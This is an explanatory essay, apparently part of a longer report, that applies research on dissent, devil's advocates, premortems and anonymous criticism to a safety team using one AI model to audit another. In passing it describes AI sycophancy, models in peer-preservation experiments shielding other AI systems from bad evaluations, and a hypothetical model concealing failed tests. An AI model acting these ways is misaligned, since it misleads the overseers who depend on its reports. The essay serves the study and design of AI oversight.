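The group could work out that C was best only by combining what its members knew. The researchers asked each student for a first choice in private, then used the answers to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed. In a control condition, every member had all the information from the start.

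| Members before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, but nobody favoured C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member favoured C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups with a dissenter did better even when no member was right. Discussions in groups that disagreed averaged about 26 minutes and covered 71% of the information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% in groups that agreed. One group that agreed mentioned no information and chose the candidate everyone favoured. Discussions weren't longer or fuller when the dissenter was right, so a correct dissenter presumably helped by making the others consider C.

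The advantage of wrong dissent over no dissent was only just statistically significant, and about three-quarters of the groups with only wrong opinions still chose the wrong candidate. The researchers also couldn't assign students at random to favour C, so students who preferred C on misleading information may have been unusual in other ways, which could explain part of their groups' success. Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement in a 1985 experiment, where 12% of groups with conflicting opinions found the best answer, compared with 24% of groups that agreed.

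The task also depended on members knowing different things. In the safety team's case, model A has read several hundred of model B's conversations that the team hasn't, so it could supply new information. A second copy of A that reads the same conversations adds another opinion but no new evidence. People in such discussions tend to repeat what everyone already knows and to mention facts that support their own preference. If A has a similar tendency, the team could counter it by asking A for observations that aren't in the team's notes, including any that count against A's conclusion.

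### Devil's advocates and unchallenged experts

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found devil's advocates more effective than unchallenged expert advice. Valacich and Schwenk report the same finding from past research in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*. They add that dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against an alternative built on opposing assumptions, also improved on expert advice.

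This is compatible with the experiments that favoured authentic dissent, because the comparisons were different. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes the expert approach as one in which staff experts prepare analyses and proposals, and the decision rests on them. Nobody argues the other side. Nemeth and colleagues instead compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. A devil's advocate can therefore be better than no opposition and worse than real opposition. The advocate is also easier to arrange, because a manager can't order someone to hold a different view.

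It is less clear why devil's advocates help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues accept that the technique improves group decisions, but point out that the improvement might come from the structure it gives the discussion. If so, an overseer could get some of the benefit by requiring reviewers to list the evidence on both sides before giving a verdict.

The safety team could ask a model to argue against releasing B. This might well lead to a better discussion than relying on a single unchallenged assessment. But the model would argue against any system if asked, so the fact that it argued against B is no evidence that B is flawed.

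### Letting the leader speak last

A manager can also avoid influencing the answers by asking for other people's views before giving their own. This helps even when nobody is afraid to disagree. Collins's *Group decision making* gives the example of a knowledgeable colleague, Jane, who supports a project. Her colleagues can sensibly treat her support as evidence, but if she is wrong, she can mislead the whole group.

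Suppose half of all targets are flawed, the team leader judges 80% of targets correctly, five engineers each judge 70% correctly, and everyone's errors are independent. If the leader speaks first, an engineer who has reached the opposite conclusion should side with the leader, because the leader is right in 63% of such disagreements. All five engineers will therefore agree with the leader, and the team will be right 80% of the time. If the engineers write down their conclusions first, their majority will be right 84% of the time. A leader who then weights all six opinions according to their accuracy will be right 88% of the time.

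The engineers in this example are all trying to be right. The loss would be greater if the leader also rewarded agreement, as in Prendergast's model. It would be smaller if the engineers reported their findings as well as the conclusion they thought most likely, because the leader could then combine the findings.

Real groups tend to settle on the view most members held at the start. Nemeth told Schlitz that a jury's final verdict matches the majority on its first ballot almost 90% of the time. Some of that match must come from the evidence, since a strong case would persuade most jurors both before and after they talked. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much the majority influenced the others, or what happens when a leader waits to speak.

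### Anonymous criticism and a written case against

Morrison and Milliken recommend formal channels that let employees speak up anonymously. These protect critics from retaliation, but can't by themselves convince anyone that management will act. They also make it harder to ask the critic questions or consider whether the critic's past reports were true.

A promise of anonymity has no obvious equivalent for an AI reporter. An employee worries about how the boss will react to the criticism. For A, the nearest thing is the reward its reports receive during training, and promising anonymity in the request doesn't change how raters score them. Developers could do more by choosing raters whose opinions A can't infer from the request. The safety team could also remove the names of B and its developers from the material, since models in the peer-preservation experiments protected both AI systems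 and human employees from bad evaluations.

Some organisations write a case against their own decisions. Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff research a stock, decide to buy it, and then spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong. They have to defend the document under questioning. Nemeth considers this about as close as a firm can get to authentic dissent without an actual dissenter. She offers no figures on whether it improved the firm's investments, so its benefit is plausible but not demonstrated.

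If the method works, it's probably because the people who made the decision have to think hard about their mistakes. A model can write a similar document in a minute, but then the team has done none of that thinking. It may be better for the team to write its own case against releasing B and have A check each factual claim against B's conversations. A can complete that task honestly whether the claims are true or false.

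### Premortems

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and asks why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, has the leader announce that the plan has failed spectacularly. Each member then works alone to write down possible reasons, including ones they would normally leave out to be polite. The members read out one reason at a time, and the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

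Klein's 2007 article cites a single study, published in 1989 by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. They found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein still wrote that the method improved people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30%.

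Suppose a team would normally list ten reasons a plan might fail, four of them right, and a premortem raises the total to 13. If the three extra reasons are all wrong, the team has found no new flaws, and the share of correct reasons has fallen from 40% to 31%.

Later experiments mostly measured confidence. Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found that confidence fell more among students who imagined that a plan had failed than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and these results don't show whether the faults the students listed were real.

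Gallop and Bischoff (2016) provide better evidence about quality. They assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams, which spent 45 minutes looking for risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew of serious problems that the original planners had missed. Experts who didn't know which method each team had used rated the risks for creativity and plausibility. Teams that did a premortem identified more good risks than teams that brainstormed, and were better at finding the problems that had occurred in the real project. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the study had at most 25 teams and used only one scenario.

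The premortem can also direct attention to the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) studied 2,345 people who were predicting sports results, setting health goals or solving anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident, but also more likely to blame luck and other things outside their control. It did not make them more likely to act to improve their results. These people were thinking about their own performance, so a team examining someone else's system might not show the same bias.

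All of these studies tested people. Product on Purpose, a software project that offers a premortem procedure for AI agents, warns users that none of the evidence comes from premortems run by or with an AI agent. This is a particular concern when the premortem is also a request for a flaw report, because the prompt "B has failed since its release. Explain why" tells A that a flaw exists, much as AuditBench's instructions told its investigator. A will describe failures even if B is sound. The safety team can still use the answers as a list of things to test, as long as it asks about each one again in a new conversation with a neutral request.

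### Better thinking and true reports

Most research on dissent measures how well people think after hearing it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that groups with real disagreement exchange more information and are less overconfident, but that neither result proves they make better decisions. Their own experiment did measure the group's decision, which was a choice of pilot, but not how accurate the dissenters were. *Dissent as a facilitator*, a review of work on creativity and performance, argues that dissent stimulates people to process and exchange information.

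According to *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), many people value dissent almost entirely for the small chance that the dissenter is right. Nemeth thinks this overlooks the benefit of dissent that is wrong. But an overseer who can't inspect the target has to care mainly about whether the reporter is right. If A's false report leads the team to cancel B's release, having had a good discussion does little to make up for the mistake.

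A wrong report is less harmful when the team can investigate. It may lead the team to look at B's conversations again and notice a different problem, just as groups with only wrong dissenters sometimes found the best pilot. Even a contrarian reporter, whose objections have a likelihood ratio of 1, could help in this way. TechTarget's *AI sycophancy* mentions a related finding in a 2026 Carnegie Mellon University working paper, where AI was measurably sycophantic but still moved participants away from their starting positions on average. The team should decide beforehand whether it wants A's reports to prompt an investigation or to tell it things it can't check. The experiments on dissent offer some support for the first use, but they don't supply the hit and false-alarm rates needed for the second.

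### What an overseer can copy from managers

Keeping the overseer's opinion out of the request is the practice that carries over most directly. TechTarget reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found almost no sycophancy when users asked a question, but 24 percentage points more when they stated the same claim. The gap widened as users expressed more certainty, although Huang and Zhang found that emphasis weakened the effect on some models. Turning statements into questions reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The safety team should therefore ask "Does B conceal failed tests?" without stating its suspicion or pleading for independence.

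Hiding an opinion is easier with a model than with staff. An employee who has worked for a manager for a year usually knows what the manager thinks, even if the manager speaks last. A new conversation with A starts without that history unless the team supplies it through project notes, file names or stored memories. Hiding the opinion still wouldn't stop a human simulator, which can predict the opinion without a hint.

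An overseer can also rerun the same model with the opposite opinion in the request, holding nearly everything else constant. A manager can't do this with an employee, who would remember the first conversation. The manager could compare two employees who had heard different opinions, but any difference in their answers might come from their skill, experience or character.

However, repeated runs of A don't replace a varied group of people, because every run starts from the same conversations. Twenty employees may have worked on different parts of a project and noticed different faults.

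*Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) describes the rules of self-protective silence as beliefs that employees absorbed from past dealings with authority. Sycophancy may develop similarly if a model trained on human approval learns when criticism is unwelcome, without anything like fear of the current overseer. The comparison shows only that silence doesn't require fear, and the two habits may work differently. But if A's caution comes from training, removing the current overseer's opinion may not remove all of it.

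### Can a model be an authentic dissenter?

A model told to criticise B is an assigned dissenter, but people disagree about whether any model can be an authentic one. TechTarget says AI can't provide independence or replace colleagues who have the insight and authority to disagree. A model also has no reputation or friendships to risk, and its stated opinion may change when someone rewords the request, so it is hard to say that it holds the opinion at all. But researchers who test models for honesty, as in the MASK benchmark, treat them as having beliefs that their statements can match or contradict. On that view, if a model concludes that B conceals failed tests and says so to a team that thinks otherwise, it is an authentic dissenter.

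The safety team can judge a report without settling whether A believes it, because tests with planted flaws and clean copies work either way. A's sincerity matters more for how people react. If Nemeth is right that dissent has its effect because listeners know the speaker means it, a team may dismiss a genuine report, assuming A is only playing a role. It may also take a false report too seriously because A sounds sincere.

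Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found disagreement without assigning it by asking each person for an opinion in private and then grouping people who differed. The safety team could similarly ask several different models the same neutral question about B, without instructing any of them to take a side, and then have the models that disagree present their evidence to each other. The team would have to keep track of every answer, because if it ran one model many times and kept only the run that accused B, it could mistake a random error for real disagreement.

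### Telling the reporter that candour is safe

Morrison and Milliken advise managers to convince employees that criticism is welcome and that nobody will suffer for offering it, and to back this up with action. Employees can watch what happens to the first person who speaks up. If she loses a promotion soon afterwards, others may conclude that the promise was false, even if the two events were unrelated.

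A can't observe any of this within a single request. Telling A "You won't be penalised for criticising B" may help if A has learned to withhold criticism that might seem unwelcome. But it also suggests that the team expects criticism, so it may only act as another cue, one that increases false alarms as well as detections.

The team can test the reassurance on both flawed and clean targets, along with a more balanced version such as "Either answer is acceptable, including that you found no flaw." If A then reports more real flaws but no more false ones, it had probably been withholding flaws it noticed.

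For a model, what developers reward in training is the equivalent of a manager's actions. If training rewards true reports even when they displease the people who asked for them, nobody has to promise in the request that candour is safe.
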